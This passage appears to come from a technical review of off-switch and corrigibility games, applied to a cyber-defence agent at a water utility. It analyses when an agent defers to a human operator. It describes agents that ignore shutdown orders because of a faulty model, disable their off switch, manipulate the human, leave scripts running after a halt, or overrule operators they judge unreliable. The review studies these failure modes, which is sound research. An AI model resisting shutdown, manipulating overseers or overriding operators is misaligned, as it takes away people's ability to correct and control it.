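because max(u, 0) is never smaller than u and never smaller than 0. The defender gains strictly from waiting whenever it gives some probability to isolation being good and some to its being bad. This holds even for a defender that is 99% sure, since the operator will catch the remaining 1% and approve everything else.

The result requires the operator's choice to depend on u. If the operator instead stopped the agent at random, so that the isolation went ahead with a fixed probability q, waiting would be worth q × E[u]. That is never more than the better of acting and standing down, so an agent that models its operator this way has no reason to wait.

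An agent that is certain of u also gains nothing by asking. It loses nothing either if the human is perfectly rational, but if the human might make a harmful mistake, the agent prefers to decide alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think deciding alone is sometimes right. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

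### An operator who makes mistakes

To allow for human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a *softmax* model, in which the human approves the action with probability

π(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u/β)).

The number β measures the human's irrationality, in the same units as the payoff. As β approaches 0, the human becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows, the decision approaches a coin toss. In this model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 1, the operator approves an isolation with a payoff of −1 about 27% of the time, but one with a payoff of −4 less than 2% of the time.

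Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, written N(μ, σ²). The agent's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(u)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of the approval curve, which shows how closely the human's decision follows the payoff, and C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. Waiting is worthwhile when the information in the human's decision outweighs that loss.

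Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, turned this into a simple threshold. The agent waits if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

The proof first takes μ to be positive, so the agent would act if it did not wait. Waiting changes the outcome only when the human blocks the action, which happens with probability 1/(1 + e^(u/β)), and the agent then forgoes u. The gain from waiting is therefore the average of −u/(1 + e^(u/β)), which equals e^(−u/2β) multiplied by −u/(e^(u/2β) + e^(−u/2β)). Multiplying a bell curve by e^(−u/2β) shifts its centre down by σ²/(2β) and rescales it. The other factor takes opposite values at u and −u, so its average is zero when the shifted curve is centred on zero, which happens at μ = σ²/(2β). The agent gains by waiting if μ is smaller than this and loses if it is larger. A symmetry argument covers negative μ, where the agent would otherwise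 switch itself off.

Suppose the defender at the water utility expects isolation to be worth 2 on average. The table compares a very uncertain defender with a fairly confident one.

| | σ = 3 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that isolation does more harm than good | 25% | 2% |
| Gain from waiting for a perfectly rational operator | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Bound σ²/(2β) when β = 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain from waiting when β = 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
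| Defender's choice when β = 1 | Waits | Isolates at once |

Both defenders have the same best guess, but only the uncertain one waits for an imperfect operator. Because the bound grows with the square of the defender's uncertainty, σ, doubling σ quadruples the range of best guesses at which it waits. Both defenders would wait for a perfect operator, but the confident one would gain so little that a delay penalty of 0.02 would be enough to stop it from waiting. The game treats delay as harmless, which it rarely is with an attacker on the network.

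The softmax model may also overstate how well operators judge serious cases. With σ = 3 and β = 1, the operator makes the wrong decision about 14% of the time, mostly when little is at stake. If the error rate were about 14% in serious and trivial cases alike, the gain from waiting would drop from about 0.3 to about 0.05. A tired operator who sees only "host isolated" may well make mistakes about serious cases too.

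### Other beliefs and other errors

Wängberg and colleagues consider both the bell curve and the softmax model unrealistic, and their analysis needs neither. They treat a fallible human as a rational player who maximises u with some probability and minimises it otherwise. For any belief and any pattern of human error, the agent's choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability P₊ that the action is good, its average payoff e₊ when good and e₋ when bad, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the human decides correctly in each case. With P₋ = 1 − P₊, the expected payoffs are

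acting: P₊e₊ + P₋e₋

waiting: P₊r₊e₊ + P₋(1 − r₋)e₋.

(The printed theorem has a wrong subscript in the second line, and the version here follows its proof.)

This suits the control server better than a bell curve does, because the defender's doubt is mostly about two possibilities. Suppose the defender gives an 80% chance to an attack, which would make isolation worth 3.5, and a 20% chance to the contractor, which would make it worth −4. The mean is again 2 and the standard deviation 3, but waiting for a perfect operator is now worth 2.8, a gain of 0.8.

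Whether the defender asks also depends on the kind of mistake the operator makes. If the operator approves every justified isolation but fails to recognise the contractor half the time, waiting is worth 2.4 and the defender still asks. If the operator always recognises the contractor but refuses half of the justified isolations, waiting is worth only 1.4 and the defender acts alone. An operator who is reluctant to shut things down can therefore lead the defender to stop asking, even though the utility may want its staff to be that cautious.

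If the operator is equally reliable in both cases, a single probability p, the *operator reliability*, describes them. A defender that leans towards isolation then waits when p is greater than G/(G + L), where G is P₊e₊, the expected benefit from good isolations, and L is −P₋e₋, the expected harm from bad ones. In the example with two possibilities, p must be above 78%. For the two bell curves in the table, it must be above about 84% with σ = 3 and 99.6% with σ = 1. Few operators are likely to be right 99.6% of the time in the middle of the night, so a defender as confident as the one with σ = 1 will seldom wait if it estimates its operator's reliability honestly.

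### What the argument assumes

The agent must maximise the human's own expected payoff. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this presupposes an agent already trying to do what a human wants, which is a difficult open problem. The water utility's defender would maximise a score that its designers chose. If that score gives no value to the water supply, the defender will treat an operator's refusal of an isolation to keep the pumps running as a mistake. Each such refusal will lower its estimate of the operator's reliability.

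The evidence must also justify the agent's uncertainty. If designers made an agent as doubtful as possible, it would ask about everything or choose badly among its options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a variant of the game in which the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Too little uncertainty is the greater danger for control. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the human sends the agent a message about their preferences. If the human is imperfect, the agent leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

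Ordinary training may not produce the kind of uncertainty that leads an agent to wait for a human. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that current methods train an agent to maximise a fixed reward and so give it no belief about what its goal should be. A capable agent may know that people chose its goal and might have chosen badly, but according to Clark, this knowledge affects its decisions only if the designers defined the goal as whatever people actually want. Clark makes the broader conjecture that most agents will treat their goals as settled, but acknowledges rival views.

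The narrower point about training does apply to the CAGE defenders, whose reward is a fixed formula. Such a defender could be unsure whether an attacker is on the server, and an operator could help it find out. But the formula already fixes how much an hour without water matters to the defender, so it has no reason to ask the operator about that. Some recent designs avoid this problem by not relying on uncertainty about preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025), for example, focuses on when to use limited human oversight.

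Finally, the human must know something about the payoff that the agent does not, and must act on it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when each side has information the other lacks, an agent may do best by not asking even a rational human. The human must also be the agent's only source of that information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. A cyber-defence agent often has another source because it can examine a machine itself. If malware analysis could settle whether the server is under attack, the agent would have less reason to ask the operator.

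### When the agent's model is wrong

The off-switch argument grew out of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a framework in which an agent tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that a programming error can remove the agent's incentive to obey.

In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, in which case the agent believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than 1, so the faulty agent ignores any advice against the risky action. Adding a shutdown button does not help, because the agent would treat any order to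 shut down as a human mistake. In 5% of cases the error coincides with θ = 1 and the human loses 50, which is enough to make the expected payoff of the whole game negative, whatever orders the human gives.

Carey's example is consistent with the earlier theorem, which concerns what an agent expects according to its own belief, but it shows how much the agent's decision to wait depends on that belief. An agent whose belief is wrong on average will still ask if the belief is wide enough. A defender with μ = 2, σ = 3 and β = 1 will wait even if isolations of this kind are usually harmful, and the operator can then refuse them. The error is dangerous when the agent gives little or no probability to the harm that the operator can see.

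The obvious repair is to program the agent to shut down whenever ordered. The human can then ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent ignores the request, for an expected payoff of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can find a route that avoids the button, the large losses return. Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't solve this, because even an agent with no fault will shut itself down to collect the reward. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can check thoroughly, and that the agent should have no incentive to remove it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work, so the dispute is mainly about how far designers can rely on the agent's model being right.

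### Whether an agent should obey an imperfect human

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models an agent that estimates what a human cares about from a series of orders. The paper proves that the best possible agent obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human makes mistakes, an agent that correctly infers the purpose behind the orders can do better by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that it judges best.

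This means that an agent can refuse an operator's order without any fault in its design. The operator cannot easily tell a justified refusal from one caused by a bad model of human preferences. Milli and colleagues accept that such models will almost certainly be wrong in practice. In their simulations, an agent whose model left out things the human cared about could do worse than one that simply obeyed. An agent whose model included irrelevant factors was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than one that simply obeyed. They therefore recommend erring towards including too much in the model.

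They also propose a trial period. The agent obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulations. It infers what the human wants from each order and checks how often that inference would have led it to obey. If the match is poor, its model is probably missing something, and it continues to obey. At the water utility, a model that omits water pressure might fail to explain why the operator keeps the control server connected even when an attack seems likely. The trial period could expose that gap before the defender began overruling the operator. In the simulations, this check improved results when the model was incomplete and did no harm when it was complete.

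Carey replies that the check relies on the agent describing actions correctly. Suppose a defender's model uses the label "isolate" both for cutting the server off completely and for cutting it off while keeping its link to the pumps. During the trial, the operator always chooses to keep the link. The defender predicts "isolate" every time, passes with a perfect score, and then cuts the server off completely. If shutting down were one of the confused actions, the agent could ignore shutdown orders permanently. The trial period still helps guard against missing preferences, but it cannot detect an error that also affects how the agent scores itself.

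### Indifference and ignorance

Other researchers have tried to keep agents from resisting human control without making them uncertain. With *indifference*, designers adjust the rewards so that the agent expects the same total whether or not someone stops it, usually by replacing the reward it would lose. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that this method can produce versions of common reinforcement learning algorithms that do not learn to prevent interruptions. A defender trained this way should have no incentive to block the operator's console just because past halts reduced its reward.

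With *ignorance*, the agent behaves as if nobody will ever stop or change it. Q-learning, a standard training method that estimates each action's long-term reward, has this property because it assumes the agent will always choose the best action in future. Ignorance is closely related to indifference. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) shows that an agent with the usual form of compensation chooses its early actions as if no shutdown order could arrive.

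Such an agent does not resist a shutdown order, but does not prepare for it either. A defender might start a background script that renews a traffic block every minute, and the script might keep running after the operator halts the defender. Under a refinement called *causal indifference*, the agent plans for both receiving and not receiving the order, but ignores its own influence on which happens. Planning for the order gives it a reason to make sure its scripts can be stopped. But neither kind of indifference gives it a reason to keep the operator well informed. In an example by Carey and Everitt, agents of both kinds manipulate the human, who then sometimes fails to order a needed shutdown.

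At the water utility, an indifferent defender that expects isolation to be worth 2 will isolate the server without asking. It will accept a halt afterwards, but the pumps may already be off by then. An uncertain defender has a reason to ask before it acts, but it will ask only while it considers the operator reliable enough. An indifferent defender should accept a halt whatever it thinks of the operator.

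An agent unsure of its goal may still manipulate the human. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, the human has one of three preferences, and the agent can distort the human's answer before acting on it. An agent that thinks it knows how the distortion works expects a payoff of more than 2/3 from manipulating the human and decoding the answer. If it is wrong about how the human reacts, the expected payoff is −2/3. Leaving the human alone and following the answer yields 2/3 whether or not the agent is right, but an agent confident in its model of the human expects more from manipulation.

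## A game between defender, attacker and operator

The off-switch game has only two players, and both want the same outcome. A defender also faces an attacker, whose behaviour determines whether an isolation protects the pumps or stops them needlessly. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop of the Alan Turing Institute add an attacker to the game in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025). They worry that a defender with access to critical infrastructure may tamper with it or disrupt it to remove an attacker. They propose giving the defender separate beliefs about its payoffs and its operator's reliability, so that asking the operator becomes its best move. Agrawal and colleagues, who published their own multi-agent game in 2026, knew of no other work on corrigibility in such settings.

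### Players, moves and knowledge

The attacker has two moves and the defender has three. Two of the defender's moves are ordinary actions. The third is to ask the operator, who picks one of those two actions, and the defender must then carry it out.

At the water utility, the attacker is either on the control server or not, and the defender can isolate the server or leave it running. The table gives the defender's payoffs. The letters follow the paper, but the numbers are invented for illustration.

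| | Attacker on the server | Attacker not on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server | a = 4 | b = −6 |
| Leave it running | c = 0 | d = 2 |

The attacker knows the payoffs, but does not know what the defender believes or that an operator is advising the defender. The defender has only a belief about the payoffs and an estimate of what the attacker is doing. The operator knows the payoffs and sees the attacker's move before answering. Wängberg and colleagues call the operator *p-rational*, meaning that it picks the action that is better for the defender with probability p and the worse one otherwise.

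Dable-Heath and colleagues assume that the operator will choose the best of the options on offer, without planning ahead or bargaining, because they think a person is very unlikely to understand an AI system's internal model of the world.

The attacker believes it faces only the defender, so the defender can predict the attacker's behaviour from the two-player game. The usual prediction is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The defender finds the attacker's equilibrium strategy for each set of payoffs it considers possible, then averages these strategies to get a probability for each of the attacker's moves. A designer who expects a cruder attack can instead assume that the attacker follows a fixed habit.

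The game assumes that the attacker does not find out about the operator. If the attacker learned that a reliable operator recognised it on the control server every time, it would do better to spend less time there, and the defender would overestimate the danger.

Dable-Heath and colleagues also restrict the game to symmetric payoffs, meaning that the attacker and defender would exchange payoffs if they exchanged moves. This restriction does not suit the server example, because it would give the attacker 4 for being on the server when the defender isolates it and −6 for being there undisturbed, roughly the opposite of what an attacker wants. The main theorem holds without the restriction, because its proof uses only the defender's payoffs and the defender's estimate of the attacker's behaviour.

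### Comparing the expected payoffs

Theorem 1, the paper's main result, says when the defender will ask. Asking must have a higher expected payoff than either action taken alone. Suppose the defender knows the payoffs in the table and gives a probability of 0.7 to the attacker being on the server. Its two actions are then worth

isolating: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = 1.0

leaving: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

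If the attacker is on the server, asking yields 4 when the operator is right and 0 when the operator is wrong, or 4p on average. If the attacker is not there, asking yields 2 or −6, which averages 8p − 6. So

asking: 0.7 × 4p + 0.3 × (8p − 6) = 5.2p − 1.8.

This is more than 1.0 when p is greater than about 0.54, and more than 0.6 when p is greater than about 0.46. The defender asks when both conditions hold, so the operator must be right more than about 54% of the time. A perfect operator would raise the defender's expected payoff from 1.0 to 3.4, and one who is right 90% of the time would raise it to 2.88.

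The theorem itself consists of two long inequalities, one for each action the defender could take alone. They reduce to a single condition, although the paper does not take this step. Call each combination of payoffs and attacker's move that the defender considers possible a case. As in the off-switch game, G is the expected benefit of isolation from the cases where it is better, and L its expected harm from the others. Compared with isolating at once, a correct answer saves L, because the operator prevents every harmful isolation, and a wrong answer loses G, because the operator blocks every useful one. Asking therefore beats isolating by pL − (1 − p)G. By the same reasoning, it beats leaving by pG − (1 − p)L. Both are positive when

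p > max(G, L) / (G + L).

In the example, G is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and L is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, which gives 2.8/5.2, or about 0.54. Dable-Heath and colleagues show that their game becomes the off-switch game when the attacker's move makes no difference and one of the defender's actions is always worth zero.

A threshold of 0.54 is undemanding, because the defender is almost undecided. With the same payoffs and other estimates of the danger, it needs a much better operator:

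| Probability that the attacker is on the server | Payoff from isolating | Payoff from leaving | Asks if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −5.0 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | −3.0 | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With these payoffs, isolating the server and leaving it running are equally good when the probability of an attacker is two-thirds. A defender that starts with an estimate of 0.7 would isolate the server, so an answer is useful to it only if "leave it running" would bring its estimate below two-thirds. An operator who is right 54% of the time (p = 0.54) is just reliable enough for that. If the defender starts at 0.99, the operator must be right 98% of the time for a contrary answer to change its decision. So the defender asks only when it would follow the answer even if it were free to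 ignore it.

### What p has to mean

A single number for operator reliability can overstate the value of asking the operator. Suppose the operator approves every isolation without looking. In the example, this operator is right 70% of the time, because the attacker is on the server 70% of the time. Putting p = 0.7 into the formula gives a payoff of 1.84 for asking. The actual payoff is 1.0, the same as isolating at once, because this operator never rejects an isolation.

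The formula fails because it uses the same probability p that the operator is right whether or not the attacker is present. This operator is always right in one case and always wrong in the other. The version by Wängberg and colleagues avoids this problem by using separate probabilities for good and bad actions. A utility that estimated p from its operator's overall record of correct decisions could easily make the mistake of using one probability for both cases, especially if most of the recorded alerts had the same cause.

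For a single decision, a defender that is uncertain about p needs only its average estimate, because the payoff from asking rises linearly with p. If it thinks the operator is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing, it should act as if p were 0.75. This holds as long as its uncertainty about the operator is independent of its uncertainty about the attack. That condition fails if the operator is probably reliable but gets confused during real intrusions.

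The defender's two beliefs are also hard to learn from the same evidence. If the operator refuses an isolation during what looks like an attack, the operator may have made a mistake, or an hour without pumps may matter more than the defender assumed. Clark notes that nobody can infer both a person's goals and their rationality from behaviour without assuming something about what the person ought to want. Designers therefore have to settle at least part of one belief in advance.

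Mistaken payoffs can stop the defender from asking when asking would be better. Suppose the designers forgot about the pumps and set the payoff of a needless isolation at −1 when its real value is −6. The defender now expects 2.5 from isolating and will ask only if p is above 0.76. If the operator is right 70% of the time in both cases, p is too low and the defender isolates the server without asking. Under the real payoffs, isolating is worth 1.0 and asking is worth 1.84. Dable-Heath and colleagues would give this defender a belief that allowed for different payoffs, but that helps only if the belief gives enough weight to the harm the designers overlooked.

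### Perfect, random and hostile operators

The paper draws three corollaries from the theorem. Under Corollary 1, a defender with a perfect operator (p = 1) will ask whenever it is at all uncertain about the relevant pairs of payoffs. Dable-Heath and colleagues conclude that a designer need only give the defender some uncertainty about these payoffs and the belief that its operator is fully rational. This is the paper's most encouraging result for designers, but it is not quite right.

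Corollary 2 covers an operator who chooses at random (p = 1/2). Asking is then worth the average of the two actions' expected payoffs, which is 0.8 in the example, so, as in the off-switch game, it can at best tie with acting alone. The tie occurs when the two actions have equal expected payoffs, which in the server example happens when the probability of an attacker is two-thirds. Dable-Heath and colleagues say it occurs when the defender is as uncertain as possible about its payoffs, but it can occur even if the defender knows every payoff.

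Corollary 3 covers an operator who understands the situation and always picks the worse action for the defender (p = 0), such as a disloyal employee or an attacker who has stolen the operator's account. Asking would then be worth −1.8 in the example, and the defender never asks. The paper's proof relies on the two inequalities being opposites, so that one must fail if the other holds. The conclusion is correct, but the reason is that neither inequality can hold, because at p = 0 each is a sum of terms that are never positive.

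An operator who is always wrong gives the defender as much information as one who is always right, since the defender could do the opposite of what the operator says. The game does not allow this, because a defender that asks has to obey. A real defender that treated the operator's reply as advice could learn to use a hostile operator's answers, but it could also learn to overrule a friendly operator it considered unreliable.

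Corollary 3 protects the network only if the defender knows its operator is hostile. A defender that still believes p is 0.9 will pass every doubtful decision to whoever has stolen the account and, with the payoffs in the table, lose an average of 1.8 each time.

### Which uncertainty makes the defender ask

Corollary 1 fails when the defender knows which action is best but is unsure how good that action is. The counterexample below and the corrected condition are not in the paper, but both follow from the expected payoffs above.

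Suppose the pumps can run safely on their local controllers, so that isolating the server is better than leaving it running whether or not the attacker is there. The defender knows this, but it thinks the advantage could be anything from 1 to 9 points, with an average of 5. A perfect operator will order the isolation every time, so asking has the same payoff as isolating at once, and the defender has no reason to prefer it. Corollary 1 nevertheless implies that the defender will ask a perfect operator, because it is uncertain about its payoffs. If the operator is right only 99% of the time, asking loses 0.05 points on average.

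The paper's proof assumes that any uncertainty about a pair of payoffs leaves some chance that either one is the larger. This assumption fails when the uncertainty affects only the size of the difference between them. If the payoff for a needless isolation in the original server example were an even chance of −1 or −11 instead of −6, the defender would know much less about its payoffs. However, G, L and the threshold of 0.54 would stay the same, because leaving a clean server alone would still be better in both cases.

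An operator can also help when the defender is certain about the payoffs. In the server example, the defender knows all four payoffs exactly, and a perfect operator still raises the defender's expected payoff from 1.0 to 3.4. The entire gain comes from the operator's ability to see whether the attacker is on the server.

The corrected condition is that the defender must be uncertain which action is better. With a perfect operator, the defender gains from asking if and only if it gives some probability to a case where isolating the server is strictly better and some to a case where leaving it running is strictly better. A case includes both the attacker's move and the payoffs, so uncertainty about either can be enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already stated the equivalent condition for the off-switch game. Dable-Heath and colleagues extend Corollary 1 to any number of actions and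 attackers, and the extension also needs the condition that no single action is best in every case.

A designer applying the proposal therefore has to find the decisions where a plausible change in the payoffs, or in the attacker's position, would make a different action best. For the control server, this might mean allowing for nearly empty tanks, which could make isolating the server harmful when it would otherwise be sensible. Just adding a few points of uncertainty to the defender's payoffs could produce a defender that is uncertain about everything and never asks the operator.

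It also affects what kind of control the argument provides. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the standard decision-theory theorem that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that uses it well. In the server example, knowing the attacker's position is worth 2.4 points to the defender, whatever the source, so the defender would stop asking the operator once a sensor could reveal it. A defender that was also unsure how much an hour without water matters would still have a reason to ask, because no network sensor can measure that.

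### The phase diagrams

Dable-Heath and colleagues show their results as *phase diagrams*, which map the defender's best choice. One axis shows how strongly the defender believes it is in one game rather than another, and the other shows how reliable the operator is. Shading marks the combinations where the defender asks the operator. The payoffs in these games are ranks from 1 to 4.

One diagram uses two games, *no conflict* and *hero*. In no conflict, the payoffs (a, b, c, d) are (4, 3, 2, 1), so the defender's first action is better whatever the attacker does. The attacker always plays its first move. In hero, the payoffs are (2, 3, 4, 1), so the defender's better action depends on the attacker's move. Hero has several equilibria, and in the one where both players use the same strategy, the attacker plays each move half the time.

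Suppose the attacker uses that strategy in hero, and let r be the probability that the defender gives to no conflict. Asking the operator then gives the defender a higher expected payoff when p is greater than (1 + r)/2. If the defender is certain it is in hero (r = 0), any operator who does better than chance is worth asking, because the defender still cannot predict the attacker's move. If it is certain it is in no conflict (r = 1), no operator is worth asking.

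The inequalities in Theorem 1 give a slightly different boundary for this pair, p > (1 + r²)/2. They multiply the average payoff of an action by the average probability of the attacker's move, which is correct only if the two are uncorrelated in the defender's belief. Here they are correlated, because the attacker always plays its first move in the game where the defender's first action is worth most. With r = 0.5 and p = 0.7, taking the first action is worth 3.25 and asking is worth 3.15. Using the theorem's averages gives 3.0 for the first action, which makes asking wrongly appear better.

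Working out each case separately before averaging avoids this problem, and the definitions of G and L above already use that order. The problem does not arise when the attacker has a fixed habit or when the defender knows its payoffs, as in the server example. The conclusions about random and hostile operators are also unaffected, because they hold in each case separately.

The best-known result in the paper's diagrams may be the average over all pairs of symmetric games with two actions. For each pair, Dable-Heath and colleagues record which choice has the highest expected payoff at every combination of belief and reliability. They then calculate how often asking is best and subtract the same figure for the more successful of the two actions. In a roughly triangular region, asking is best more often than either action. The defender asks most when it is unsure which game it is in and the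 operator is almost always right, and the operator error it tolerates grows almost in proportion to its uncertainty. The diagram omits values of p below 1/2, where the defender never prefers to ask.

For games with three actions, they average over a sample of pairs to save computation. There is still a clear region where the defender asks, but the error it tolerates now grows more slowly than the uncertainty. They attribute this to an unreliable human giving the defender less useful information.

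These averages show that the region is not peculiar to one carefully chosen game, but they are a poor guide to any particular network. They measure how often asking is best, but not how much it gains. They also give equal weight to every symmetric game, including the no-conflict game, in which the attacker and defender both do best in the same outcome. Dable-Heath and colleagues present the averages as an illustration and advise designers to calculate the region for their own scenario.

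Replacing payoffs with ranks also changes the answer. An appendix to the paper argues that the equilibrium depends only on the order of a player's preferences, but the size of each payoff matters to a defender that averages over several possibilities. Ranked from 1 for the worst to 4 for the best, the payoffs at the water utility become a = 4, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 3. With the same 0.7 probability of an attacker, the defender now asks only if p is above 0.70, because the ranks don't reflect that a needless isolation is by far the worst outcome.

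### More actions and constant questions

Dable-Heath and colleagues acknowledge that real networks have more actions, attackers and defenders than their games. The theorem requires one inequality for each action the defender could take alone, and each inequality gets longer as attackers are added. The CAGE 2 defender has 145 actions, so the theorem would require 145 comparisons, which a computer can make easily. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is much harder to compute, and Dable-Heath and colleagues say this could make the analysis impractical without stronger assumptions about how attackers behave.

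They also expect deference to weaken as the number of actions grows, based on a comparison between two and three actions. The effect depends on how operators make mistakes. There is only one wrong choice when there are two actions, but a mistaken operator choosing among 145 might pick something nearly as good as the best action, or something disastrous, so p alone no longer determines the value of asking the operator.

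Having more actions to choose from does not always make the defender defer less to the operator. Suppose the defender has no information that distinguishes its actions, and each action's possible payoffs are spread evenly around the same average. If a mistaken operator always picks the worst action, the defender asks whenever p is above 1/2, however many actions there are. If a mistaken operator picks at random, the defender asks whenever p is above zero. The expected decline in deference is plausible for some networks, but the paper does not establish it as a general rule.

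The opposite problem is a defender that queries its operator too often. Dable-Heath and colleagues point out that an agent that depends on a human for every action is no longer autonomous. They leave designs that query the human only in critical cases to later work. If KEEP, one of the public CAGE 4 defenders, queried its operator before each Restore, the operator would get a query every six or seven steps.

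Theorem 1 does not distinguish critical decisions from trivial ones. If every payoff in the server example were a hundred times smaller, as for an idle laptop, the threshold would still be 0.54, and the defender would ask about the laptop as readily as about the control server. A small fixed penalty for each question would change this. With p = 0.9, asking gains 1.88 points for the server but less than 0.02 for the laptop, so a penalty of 0.05 would stop the defender from asking about the laptop but not about the server. The game has no penalty for asking or for the time spent waiting for an answer.

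The paper also covers a game in which two agents cooperate under one human, and the possibility that a learning defender will eventually stop asking the human. Both affect larger networks.

### No test in a network simulator

Nobody appears to have implemented the adversary game in CybORG or any other network simulator, so no experiment has measured how much disruption the defender would avoid or how often it would ask the operator.

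The closest work in a simulator gives the operator a different kind of control, the ability to change the defender's priorities while it is running. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) modified CAGE 2 to include three servers (authentication, database and front-end) whose safety does not affect the reward. A defender trained on that reward protected the operational server and neglected these three. Mujtaba and colleagues then combined the defender's policy with a second one that favours actions protecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the neglected servers. The operator can choose the priority and how much weight it gets.

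This partly avoids the retraining that new goals usually require. Mujtaba and colleagues measured the share of steps on which the defender took an action that served the chosen priority. The original defender scored zero. With the second policy in full control, the score was close to 1.0, which is unsurprising because that policy is built to favour the actions being counted, but the defender earned less of its original reward. The alternative, training with a bonus for these actions, scored about 0.91 on a network of 16 machines but collapsed on the largest networks, which had up to 61.

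They also tested a rule that gives the second policy control only while an attacker is affecting one of the three servers. It scored about 0.52, hardly better than the 0.51 from a constant equal mix. One reason is that the rule doesn't react until one step after the damage begins.

Each of these defenders has to interpret the priority its operator sets, and none can ask a question or estimate how reliable the operator is. The availability score rises when a defender prevents or repairs the effects of an attack, so restoring a compromised server can improve the score even though the Restore itself interrupts the service. An operator who chose availability as the priority could therefore still get a defender that repeatedly takes servers offline.

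CybORG can also include human players. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* describes an interactive version of a CAGE scenario in which people play the defender, alongside a computer model of human decision-making. The model's decisions against two attackers resembled those people made in a later experiment. A similar model could simulate the operator more realistically than one that errs at random with a fixed probability, although nobody in this setup answers an agent's questions.

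Much of what a test would need is therefore available. The simulator tracks the attacker's position, so it could generate operator answers with whatever reliability the designer chose, and the designer could add asking the operator to the defender's list of actions. The defender would be harder to build, because the theorem requires explicit probabilities for the attacker's position and the payoffs, and most trained policies do not produce them. A simulated operator who read the attacker's position from the simulator would also have better information than the staff of a real water utility, who would see much the same alerts as the defender.

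## What the operator must know, and how quickly the operator must answer

The adversary game favours asking the operator partly because Dable-Heath and colleagues generously assume that the operator sees the attacker's move before answering, and that the answer arrives at once with no penalty for asking. The night operator at a water utility may see no more than the defender does, and may take ten minutes to reach a screen.

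### An operator who sees the same alerts

In the server example, the defender puts the probability that an attacker is on the control server at 0.7, and isolating the server at once is worth 1.0. Suppose the operator sees the same alerts, interprets them as well as the defender does, and knows nothing else. The operator also arrives at 0.7, where isolating is the better choice, and so answers "isolate" every time. Asking is then also worth exactly 1.0, so the defender gains nothing from it, because the operator has no information that the defender lacks.

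One extra fact can change this. Suppose the operator can check the visitors' book at the gate. When the strange process belongs to a contractor, the contractor has signed in 80% of the time. When an attacker is on the server, the book still has a contractor's signature 10% of the time by coincidence. If the operator finds a signature, the probability of an attacker falls to about 23%, and the operator leaves the server running. If there is no signature, the probability rises to about 91%, and the operator isolates the server. Asking the operator is now worth 2.64, compared with 3.4 if the operator could see the attacker directly, so the visitors' book provides about two-thirds of the possible gain.

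This operator never makes an error of judgement but is right only 87% of the time. Operator reliability, p, therefore depends on what the operator knows as well as how well the operator thinks, and training will do little to raise it if the operator cannot check the visitors' book because it is locked in an office. Dable-Heath and colleagues note that the agent's incentive to ask the operator resembles the incentive in active learning, where a program chooses which questions to put to a person, but they leave the comparison to later work.

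### When each side knows something the other does not

Usually the operator and the defender each have only some of the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* analyses this case for an agent and a perfectly rational human who share the same payoff. If the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows, there is a best plan in which the agent always waits for the human's decision. If the agent knows everything relevant that the human knows, there is a best plan in which it never waits. Both results can hold even when neither has complete information.

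Between these extremes, the agent may do best by sometimes acting alone, even though the human makes no mistakes. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows which operating system version is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
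|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide knowing only the version. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the human approves. The expected payoff is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. This plan loses 1 point when legacy code runs on version 2.0, but gains the 3 points that the human would have turned down on version 1.0 without knowing the code was legacy.

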